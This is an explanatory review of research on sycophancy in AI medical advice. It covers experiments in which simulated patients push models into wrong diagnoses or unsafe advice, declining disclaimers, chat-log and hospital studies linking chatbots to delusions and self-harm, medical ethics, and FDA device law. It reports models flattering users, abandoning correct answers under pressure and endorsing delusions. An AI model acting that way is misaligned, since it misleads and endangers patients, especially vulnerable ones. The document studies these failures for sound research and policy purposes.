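Most of these experiments ended after one reply, but patients can argue with an answer they dislike. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, turned 1,391 exam questions and case reports into patients' accounts of their own symptoms. Nine models each listed the five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted on a different diagnosis for three turns without adding any new symptoms.

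The researchers varied how wrong the patient was by having them name a disease close to the right one, an unrelated disease, or an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome". On average, the models made the close but wrong diagnosis their first choice in 32.1% of conversations.

The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were free to use in their companies' chat assistants. Both did much better than average. Claude adopted the close wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude never adopted an invented disease, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations and Gemma 3 27B, an older Google model, in 50%.

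These figures understate how often the models changed their diagnoses, because a model can drop its own diagnosis without accepting the patient's. When the patient argued for the close wrong diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its first choice in 29.5% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%. On the exam cases, each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy. When the patient only expressed doubt, without naming a disease, the nine models changed their first choice in 65% of conversations, more often than they did for most of the patients who argued for a particular disease. The models seem to have reacted more to the objection itself than to what the patient believed, as in earlier research that simply asked models "are you sure?"

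GPT-5.6 Luna gave up 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain even when the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question, so some of its apparent sycophancy under pressure is ordinary inconsistency.

The patient's story also mattered. Patients who said that they had a rare disease and that doctors had dismissed them for years persuaded the models most often, in 43% of conversations on average and 9.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. This makes the problem harder to fix, because some people with rare diseases really do wait years for a diagnosis, and a model should not learn to dismiss them.

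*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested models on advice about what to do, rather than on diagnosis. Its 600 scripted conversations cover cases where the right advice is not in dispute, such as demanding antibiotics for a virus or putting off care for stroke symptoms. The patient states an unsafe belief and then presses it in four more turns. The table shows the share of unsafe answers at each turn, averaged over 20 models.

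| Turn | What the patient does | Unsafe agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Asks the question and states the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites their own past experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Says that friends and family agree | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models could mostly give the safe answer, as their first-turn responses show. Unsafe answers fell at the third turn, but this was not much of a recovery, because 46% of the answers there were too vague to count as safe or unsafe. The models did worst when patients played down symptoms that needed urgent attention.

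Most of the 20 were downloadable models, several of them small or fairly old, so the averages are weak evidence about leading commercial systems. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, but 21.9% of its answers were unsafe, and half of its conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also recent, but 66.1% of its answers were unsafe.

One conversation concerns taking two products that both contain acetaminophen, the danger that the Tylenol question can lead to. GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, gave safe advice for three turns. It gave in when the patient cited outside material and demanded agreement, despite instructions for that conversation not to be sycophantic.

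### Why the rates differ so much

In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), the same GPT-OSS-120B gave up only 0.41% of its correct answers when a user challenged them, while Joy and Farhan classed 34.9% of its answers as unsafe. Ping and colleagues used factual questions from US government health websites, challenged the model only once, and discarded every conversation in which its first answer was wrong. Joy and Farhan pressed the model for four turns and counted an answer as unsafe if it gave practical support to the belief, even with warnings attached. Ping and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B to judge all the answers, including its own, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters.

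Across the five downloadable models that Ping and colleagues tested, users persuaded the models to abandon 6.99% of their correct answers. When the user stated the false claim together with the question, the models endorsed it in 2.53% of cases. *SycEval*, by contrast, had found more sycophancy when the false claim came first. In Ping and colleagues' 1.2 million trials on 500 questions, sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. Two studies could therefore report different rates for the same model just because they chose different questions.

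Commercial models' rates of sycophancy also range from low to high. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* (2026) used 200 cases with an agreed correct treatment, in which nine kinds of user challenged five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. Only 7.1% of the responses were sycophantic. In Peng, Wang and colleagues' *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 20 models for unnecessary care. At least one model gave in every time, but two followed the guidelines in every encounter, which shows that resistance is possible, at least in the three situations tested.

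The effect of authority also depends on the set-up. In Ping and colleagues' experiment, claiming to be a physician multiplied the odds of overturning a correct answer by 2.6 compared with a layperson, and claiming to be a medical student multiplied them by 2.2. A medical student has little authority, so something besides deference to expertise must be involved. Geduk and colleagues note that in the study with nine kinds of user, vulnerable users such as a medical student had more influence than authorities.

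Invented evidence had an even less predictable effect. When users included fake sources in the first question, sycophancy rose from 2.0% to as much as 3.1%. When they used fake sources to challenge the model's earlier answer, sycophancy fell from 8.7% to as little as 5.7%. The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they examined the sources more closely after they had given an answer. These results seem to conflict with the 73.4% that Joy and Farhan found when patients cited articles and videos. But those patients had already pressed the model twice, so their persistence may explain the high figure more than the sources do.

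### Instructions, verified answers and medical training

Telling a model not to be sycophantic helps somewhat. In Joy and Farhan's experiment, this reduced unsafe answers from 58.0% to 43.9%. But it delayed the first unsafe answer by less than one turn on average, so a persistent patient would often still get one.

A developer can also put the verified answer into the model's instructions, as a health service might do by connecting a chatbot to its reference material. Ping and colleagues found that this reduced sycophancy from 3.7% to 1.3% when the false claim came with the question, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when the user challenged an earlier answer. This is some of the clearest evidence that ignorance is not the explanation, because the models had already answered correctly and had the verified answer in their instructions when they changed their answers.

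Extra training on medical material seems to help one family of models resist leading questions. Google's MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma 3, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of this training. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, a patient who suggested a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one changed MedGemma's first choice of diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations and Gemma's in 79.2%. MedGemma still accepted an invented disease about a quarter of the time.

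*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports nearly opposite results, which come from EchoBench, a 2025 test with medical images. Specialist medical models such as LLaVA-Med went along with leading questions in more than 95% of trials, compared with 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of those failures occurred because the specialist models couldn't follow instructions at all. The specialist and general models also differed in much more than medical training, so comparing MedGemma with Gemma gives better evidence of what that training does. All these studies tested general assistants or the underlying models, not finished health chatbots with their own instructions and safeguards.

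Letting a model reason before it answers has mixed effects. In Joy and Farhan's experiment, more reasoning made the first unsafe answer come 1.8 turns later in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.4 turns earlier in Phi-4-Mini. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that models trained to reason often used that reasoning to justify a wrong suggestion from an authority. Geduk and colleagues left the reasoning modes off, as did Manoranjan and colleagues, so their results may not apply when those modes are on.

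### Disclaimers and advice to see a doctor

A safety message might limit the damage from a wrong answer by prompting the user to check it, but chatbots have largely stopped giving disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 questions based on common internet searches to models from 2022 to 2025 and counted these disclaimers.

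| Year of model | Answers with a disclaimer |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

For medical images such as X-rays and mammograms, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers with images, even though users cannot tell which of their answers are wrong. Questions about drug safety and interactions received the fewest disclaimers of any question type, at 2.5% over the whole period, but a false premise about a drug can be especially dangerous.

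The trend is less smooth than it looks from the yearly averages. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in 2024, but by 2025 GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't describe the model's own limits. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both disclaimers and referrals and got very different results. In July 2025, Reis put 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. All four models gave stronger advice as the cases became more urgent. For the most urgent cases, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 mostly told the patient to get help immediately.

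The two results are compatible. By 2025 the models rarely said they were not doctors, but they regularly told people to see one. Reis also kept only questions about undiagnosed symptoms, for which a referral is the obvious advice. But three of the four models usually gave an explicit referral even for problems the human raters considered suitable for self-care. People may stop paying attention to the advice to see a doctor if nearly every answer includes it.

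A warning also does little good if the rest of the answer contradicts it. Joy and Farhan found that many unsafe answers mentioned risks or recommended professional care, then gave the patient a dose or a reason to wait. Tests that only look for a warning would pass such answers. Models differ widely in how often they give warnings. In the aneurysm study, more than 92% of Claude's replies to anxious patients contained a clinical disclaimer, compared with less than 1% of ChatGPT's.

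General warnings about sycophancy may not protect users. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which such warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

### Simulated and documented harm

Nobody in these experiments took a drug or refused an operation because of an answer. Most of the patients were scripts or other language models, and sometimes used clinical terms that few laypeople know. Reis used questions from real patients but did not study what anyone did with the answers.

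Manoranjan and colleagues describe a death that *The New York Times* reported in 2026. Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, came to believe through conversations with an AI that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. Both beliefs were false. The AI supported them with a study that it described inaccurately. His son contacted two of the study's authors, both doctors, who contradicted the AI, but Riley still refused treatment. He agreed to it only when it was too late, and died of the cancer.

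As in the experiments, the AI kept reinforcing a belief that the evidence contradicted. But the case also involved plain factual errors, so the death should not be attributed to sycophancy alone, and nobody can know how long Riley would have lived with earlier treatment. Other reports concern mental illness. Niculescu cites 12 hospitalisations in one year for psychotic episodes linked to chatbots, as well as lawsuits alleging that conversations with chatbots led to deaths, though these allegations do not establish the cause.

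Reports like these show that serious harm can happen but not how often it does. Estimating that would require knowing how often people approach a chatbot with a dangerous misconception, how often it agrees, how often they act on the answer, and how often a doctor, pharmacist or relative steps in first. The experiments measure only how often models agree. Even a small rate of harmful agreement could affect many people, given the number of health conversations people have with chatbots. Joy and Farhan cite a study of more than 500,000 such conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

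## What is ethically wrong with pleasing medical advice

It can be wrong to give agreeable medical advice even when no injury follows. A doctor who calls a lump harmless without examining it has treated the patient badly, even if the lump turns out to be a cyst. The reasons come from four duties that medical ethics places on people who advise patients:

1. They should tell the truth, including how sure they are.
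2. They should avoid causing harm.
3. They should respect the patient's choice, which means giving the patient the true information that the choice depends on.
4. They should be fair, and not leave the cost of errors to the people least able to spot them.

If sycophantic replies breach these duties, it is wrong to offer patients a system that produces such replies when there is a reasonable way to prevent them. The duties fall on the people who build and offer the system, not on the chatbot. Companies know that people ask their chatbots medical questions, and the chatbots answer them. A developer could argue that a general-purpose chatbot is not a medical adviser, but that argument would be more convincing if the chatbot declined such questions.

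### Truthfulness

Suppose a doctor has decided that a patient's sudden, severe headache is a migraine and asks a chatbot which findings support this. The chatbot lists the patient's nausea and dislike of bright light. Both fit a migraine, but they also fit bleeding around the brain, which the reply doesn't mention. The reply is misleading even though every statement in it is true, so the duty of truthfulness has to cover omissions.

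The doctor will probably also treat the reply as a second opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor's first diagnosis is right 70% of the time and that the chatbot agrees with 95% of right diagnoses. Its agreement should then raise the doctor's confidence to 96% if it agrees with only 10% of wrong diagnoses, but to only 82% if it agrees with half of them. A doctor who doesn't know how often the chatbot agrees with wrong diagnoses cannot tell which figure applies.

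One objection is that kindness has clinical value. Patients who fear being judged often hold things back, so a harsh chatbot might get worse information and give worse advice. But this is an argument for a kind manner, which is compatible with telling the truth. If someone hopes that a breast lump is nothing, a chatbot can truthfully say that most such lumps are not cancer, as long as it adds that a doctor still needs to examine this one.

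### Avoiding harm

A parent whose child has a cold wants antibiotics. If a chatbot agrees that the child needs them, the child may get diarrhoea, a rash or, rarely, a dangerous allergic reaction, with no benefit. Unnecessary antibiotics also help resistant bacteria to spread. The parent may accept these risks, but the child and the other people affected have not, so the parent's wishes alone do not justify the chatbot's agreement.

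Doctors also please patients, and some prescribe antibiotics for viral infections because they think the parents expect it. This is a fault in doctors too, so it doesn't excuse the chatbot. But the chatbot adds little harm if the parent would otherwise have seen a doctor who gives in. A change to a chatbot can still affect far more people than one doctor does. A single update to GPT-4o made the model more flattering to its users all at once.

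### Reassurance in obsessive–compulsive disorder

People with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive, frightening thoughts and try to relieve the anxiety with compulsions, such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance. The disorder is a hard case for the argument because the pleasing answer can be accurate. For example, someone might ask whether they could have caught HIV from touching a door handle. "No" is true, kind and what the person wants to hear, but the doubt returns after a while and they ask again.

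In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) explain why reassurance can maintain the illness. In the best-supported psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, patients deliberately face what they fear and hold back from the compulsion. A patient might touch a door handle and then neither wash nor ask anyone about it. The patient expects a catastrophe and stays uncertain long enough to find that it doesn't come. According to current theory, this leaves the old association with danger in place but builds a competing association with safety. Reassurance can end the uncertainty before the patient has learned anything.

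Relatives give reassurance too, and symptoms often worsen when they do. But relatives get tired of answering, and a therapist can ask them to stop. A chatbot answers immediately and without limit, and the user can rephrase the question until the answer addresses their exact fear. A sycophantic model might also reinforce the fear by listing remote ways of catching the infection. People with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied with supposed flaws in their appearance, can upload photographs and ask the chatbot to judge how they look as often as they like.

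The evidence for all this comes from research on reassurance between people. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether a chatbot's reassurance interferes with the learning that treatment depends on. They also point out that products change quickly and that, by their own reasoning, a model that hedges more should do less damage.

If they are right, a good reply must be more than accurate. The answer about the door handle meets the duty to be truthful but may still breach the duty to avoid harm. A patient who has started exposure treatment has normally agreed to go without reassurance, so a chatbot that withheld the answer would be respecting the patient's decision, even though withholding it looks paternalistic.

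It is less clear what a chatbot should do when it does not know of any treatment. The first time a user asks the question about HIV, it deserves an ordinary answer. By the tenth version in one evening, a better reply would point out the repetition, say that another answer is unlikely to help for long, and suggest talking to a therapist. Zaboski and colleagues stress that frustrating the patient is not therapeutic in itself, and that never answering is not a solution. Treating every worried user as obsessional would also fail someone who has just found a lump.

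### Choice and true information

Suppose that person would rather wait a few months and asks whether that is all right. They are entitled to wait, even against advice. But if the chatbot wrongly says that waiting is safe, they will decide based on a false idea of the risk. Telling them the actual risk therefore helps them make their own choice. It would be paternalistic to refuse to discuss waiting, or to repeat the warning in every reply after they had understood it. Patients can also decline information, such as their chances of survival, and a chatbot can respect that without telling them anything false.

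Users may nevertheless want agreeable advice, and some people think they should have it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how such advice affects people, using personal conflicts instead of illnesses. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate is fixed at zero for 2,000 of the cases, which were Reddit posts chosen because readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those cases. The human advisers were Reddit users and newspaper-style columnists, so the comparison does not show that models please people more than doctors do.

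The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. The table shows how far the supported participants' average ratings differed from the criticised participants' ratings on seven-point scales.

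| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Yet participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. They described the supportive and critical models as objective about equally often. Believing that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but not its influence on them.

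These experiments had no neutral condition, although people sometimes describe them as comparing flattering with neutral advice. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The table therefore compares approval with disapproval, and the differences may be partly due to criticism making people more contrite. In the live chat, the critical model was also instructed to disapprove of whatever the user had done, so some participants who thought they were in the right may have been correct.

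Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral comparison, by having a second call to the model remove any validating language from its replies. The effects were smaller. In one study of 1,099 people, a flattering conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this result suggests that criticism contributed to the earlier effects.

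In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who talked to the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who talked to the neutral version. They spent no less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no better. In another of the studies, users of the flattering version felt more strongly after a single conversation that they had talked the problem through enough. With a medical problem, the same feeling might lead someone to put off seeing a doctor, though nobody has tested this.

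Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Their preference was real, but it was hardly consent to being misinformed. Developers can also give people much of what they were choosing without changing the content of the advice. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a friendly tone had no detectable effect on whether participants thought they were in the right, so warmth does not seem to be what distorted their judgement.

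Blunt models may also drive people away, and the ratings of willingness to return give this some support. A patient who leaves an honest chatbot for a flattering one is worse off, which is a good reason for tact. A company whose chatbot corrects users may also lose them to a competitor whose chatbot doesn't. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market is unlikely to solve this problem and suggest that regulators could require audits of models' behaviour before release.

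The study's senior author, the linguist and computer scientist Dan Jurafsky, called for the same thing more bluntly in Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). He described sycophancy as a safety issue that "needs regulation and oversight", and asked for stricter standards to stop "morally unsafe models" from spreading. The study was about personal advice, so the case for overseeing medical advice depends on the separate evidence that models also give in to users on medical questions.

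### Chatbots and delusions

A person with a delusion holds a belief so firmly that contrary evidence does not change it. In the early stages, the person may still have doubts, and a chatbot that agrees with the belief could remove them. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally propose a mechanism of this kind, in which a user's existing vulnerability interacts with a model's sycophancy and invented facts.

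Some of the evidence comes from single cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had triggered the episode, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed.

Chat logs show more fully what models say to people in this state. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users' conversations with chatbots, which the users or their families had reported as harmful. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. That figure includes summaries of what the user had just said, which good counsellors also give, but 37.5% of messages attributed grand importance to the user or the user's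 ideas, which is harder to defend. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

These logs show that chatbots have reinforced delusions, sometimes for months. They cannot be used to estimate how common this is, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusions. The study also had no comparison group, such as people with similar delusions who used no chatbot.

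Hospital records give a rough idea of how common psychosis linked to chatbot use is. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, the researchers found 28 (0.013%) with such psychosis, 61% of them in a first episode. The chatbot had mostly worsened existing symptoms (64%) and had rarely set off new ones. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it, so some patients would probably have had AI-themed delusions without using a chatbot.

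Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Moore and colleagues report that the search found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. A search at Vanderbilt found 28 cases, 24 of them after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Vanderbilt researchers connect this timing with the model's sycophancy, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were also growing. Both searches could find only what staff had asked about and written down, so they may have missed many cases.

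The evidence that models respond badly to psychotic prompts is stronger than the evidence that their replies cause or worsen psychosis. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* describes an experiment in which every tested version of ChatGPT gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to such prompts, at a rate the researchers considered clinically unacceptable. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, says that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. People who are becoming unwell may also turn to chatbots more, which would produce the same association between chatbot use and psychosis. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study that would compare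 patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

A developer doesn't need proof of causation before acting, because agreeing with a delusion has no medical benefit to weigh against the risk. A chatbot can still respond warmly by acknowledging that someone feels watched and is frightened, without agreeing that anyone is watching them. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that validating patients' experience may help them start relying on clinicians and family.

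### Fairness

The doctor with the headache patient can order a scan or ask a colleague. The parent can ask a pharmacist, and the person with the lump can see a doctor, unless the chatbot has persuaded them that they do not need to. Someone in a first psychotic episode may no longer be able to judge the reply at all. The same sycophantic model therefore poses very different risks to these people, and it does the most harm to those least able to protect themselves.

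Money may widen the gap. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that GPT-5 did better in the ChatGPT experiment than the free product most people used, and that people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor. Age also matters. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a survey in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the age when psychosis most often begins, used generative AI for mental health advice.

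The appeal to users' choice is weakest here. Niculescu cites an analysis of 3,600 Reddit posts in which people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought validation from chatbots. These users may want agreement most when it is most dangerous to them. Vulnerable people are not necessarily the only ones affected, since Ibrahim and colleagues did not find larger effects among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. Pleasing advice is unfair because some people are less able to recover from a bad answer.

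### Who is responsible

Suppose a clinic puts a chatbot on its website. A parent tells it that their child's cold needs antibiotics, and the chatbot writes a note for the doctor saying that a bacterial infection is likely. The doctor prescribes amoxicillin without examining the child, who has a severe allergic reaction. The developer, the clinic, the doctor and the parent all contributed to the harm, and each can blame the other three.

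The doctor's failure to examine the child does not lessen the developer's blame for failing to test the model. It is more useful to ask what each of them knew and could reasonably have done than to divide the blame between them.

The developer chose what to reward in training and, unlike anyone else involved, can look for sycophancy across a huge number of conversations. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* quotes the researchers who proposed those three goals as saying that "those who deploy an AI will need to take responsibility" for how they define alignment and how far they achieve it. The developer probably did not intend the model to mislead anyone, but people are also responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Since the GPT-4o episode, no developer can plausibly claim that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

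In a large company, it can be hard to identify who made a decision. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions meant to identify that person, such as which executive answers for sycophancy, how far that executive's pay depends on user growth, and whether the company notified users who had received dangerous replies. Georgetown Law (2025) also recommends publishing who authorised each release and keeping safety decisions separate from revenue decisions.

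The clinic knew that its users would be patients asking about their own children, which the developer may not have known. It could have tested the chatbot with a few leading questions before putting it online. The doctor carries much of the responsibility for the prescription, having had the training to doubt the note and the opportunity to examine the child. Doctors can also ask patients what a chatbot has told them, a question that standard intake questionnaires don't cover, according to Zaboski and colleagues.

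The parent is least to blame. People ask for medical advice because they may be wrong, and a system that works only for those who already know the answer fails at its purpose. Someone who knows better and keeps rephrasing a question until the chatbot agrees is more to blame, but not if they have OCD, because repeated asking is part of the illness.

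## How medical-device and professional rules apply to chatbot advice

A developer who can foresee sycophancy has a moral duty to look for it, but has a legal duty only if some law covers the product. In the United States, the obvious candidate is medical-device law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Whether that law applies depends mainly on what the developer says the chatbot is for, and much less on what the chatbot tells people.

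### How US law defines a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. Software can meet this definition. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the first step is to identify the product's intended use, meaning the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. The agency can infer that intent from the product's advertising or design, or from how the company sells it.

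A company shows medical intent when it advertises a chatbot for diagnosing children's infections, but usually not when it offers a general assistant for writing, coding and answering questions, even if thousands of parents ask it about infections. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* calls this a regulatory gap that has allowed language models into medical use without device review.

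The FDA could argue that some general chatbots are medical devices, even if their developers don't advertise them for medical use. Under the federal regulation on intended use, a company's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose can count as evidence that the company intends that use. The regulation bars the FDA from relying on such knowledge alone only when healthcare providers use a device that is already authorised or exempt from review. Developers of general chatbots know that people ask the chatbots medical questions. However, the FDA left general chatbots out of its 2025 meeting on AI for mental health.

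### Software that advises clinicians

Some software escapes device law even though its purpose is plainly medical. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that help clinicians make decisions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. A program has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
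3. It gives its recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion rules out software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers.

That guidance, issued on 6 January 2026, replaced a 2022 version. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the older version added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the 2022 version, exempt software had to offer a list of treatment options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation.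 Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* gives the example of a program that suggests one antibiotic to a clinician, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI and that, unusually, the agency issued it without asking for public comment.

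The fourth criterion is meant to stop doctors from trusting software too much. Sycophancy is a different problem, in which the software produces answers that support the doctor's existing view. In the migraine case, the chatbot supported the doctor's diagnosis without mentioning bleeding around the brain. The symptoms it listed were accurate, so reviewing them would not reveal the omission. A program could therefore satisfy the criterion and still confirm a wrong diagnosis.

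### Wellness products

The law also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. A separate FDA policy, revised on the same day in January 2026, covers low-risk wellness products. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists some permitted claims for these products, such as promoting relaxation, managing stress or improving the flow of "qi" energy. According to Foley's *Digital Health Policy*, the two revised documents relax the rules for wearables and other low-risk products.

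The FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk software that meets the definition of a device. One example in its briefing paper is an app that offers a coping "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition when they feel more anxious.

The same advice can therefore have a different legal status depending on who receives it and how the company describes it.

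| Product | Likely position under US device law |
| --- | --- |
| General chatbot with no medical claims | Usually outside |
| Chatbot sold for managing everyday stress | Usually outside, as a low-risk wellness product |
| Program that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor and shows its reasons | Exempt, or the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| The same program sold to parents | Device |
| Chatbot that a doctor prescribes for depression | Device that needs FDA review |

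A wellness label is based on what the company claims about its product, but users can raise any subject with a chatbot. Someone might start using a stress app because of a difficult manager, and a month later tell it that colleagues are poisoning the coffee. If the app agrees, the user is in much more danger than users of a wellness product are expected to face. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued similarly at the FDA's 2025 meeting that wellness and mental health products overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

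### Device-like advice from general models

Developers often say that their models are not for clinical decisions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, tested whether models can keep to that limit. They wrote prompts in which a clinician described a case and asked GPT-4 or Llama 3 for advice, then asked again as the case developed. The prompts included one or several examples of answers that would keep the software outside the FDA's definition of a device. They ran each combination of model and prompt five times because the models' answers vary.

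Both models readily gave device-like advice anyway, most often in emergencies. In its guidance, the FDA treats emergencies as a special case because it assumes that a clinician with no time cannot properly review the software's reasons. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman describes how the models responded to a probable cardiac arrest. Both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama 3 suggested an intravenous line, which only a trained clinician should attempt.

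The law depends on a model's intended use and not on its output alone, so these results don't make the models illegal. A 2024 preprint of the study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, described such advice as violating the FDA's requirements. The published version says more cautiously that the advice suggests a need for regulation if anyone formally deploys the models in clinics. The study used two models that are now old, and it did not measure whether the advice was right or whether the models gave in to the user. It does show that telling a model not to give medical advice doesn't reliably stop it from doing so.

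Weissman suggests three ways forward. Developers could find better ways to restrict a model to its authorised use. The FDA could create a new kind of authorisation for general medical advice, although Weissman doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range. The FDA could also set different rules for clinicians and bystanders. Only the new authorisation would bring a general chatbot's everyday medical answers under review, where the FDA could check how often the chatbot agrees with mistaken patients.

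### The FDA's advisers on AI therapy

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives advice and cannot make rules, met to discuss generative AI for mental health. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. The chair limited the discussion to products intended for mental health conditions, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

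In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), Anthony Becker, a US Navy psychiatrist and invited speaker, said the technology's two main vulnerabilities were sycophancy and models' poor ability to judge when they might be wrong. He attributed sycophancy to human-feedback training, which is probably only part of the cause, but he was right that nobody expects a doctor to be sycophantic. Another invited speaker, Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily, warned about sycophantic design in consumer products.

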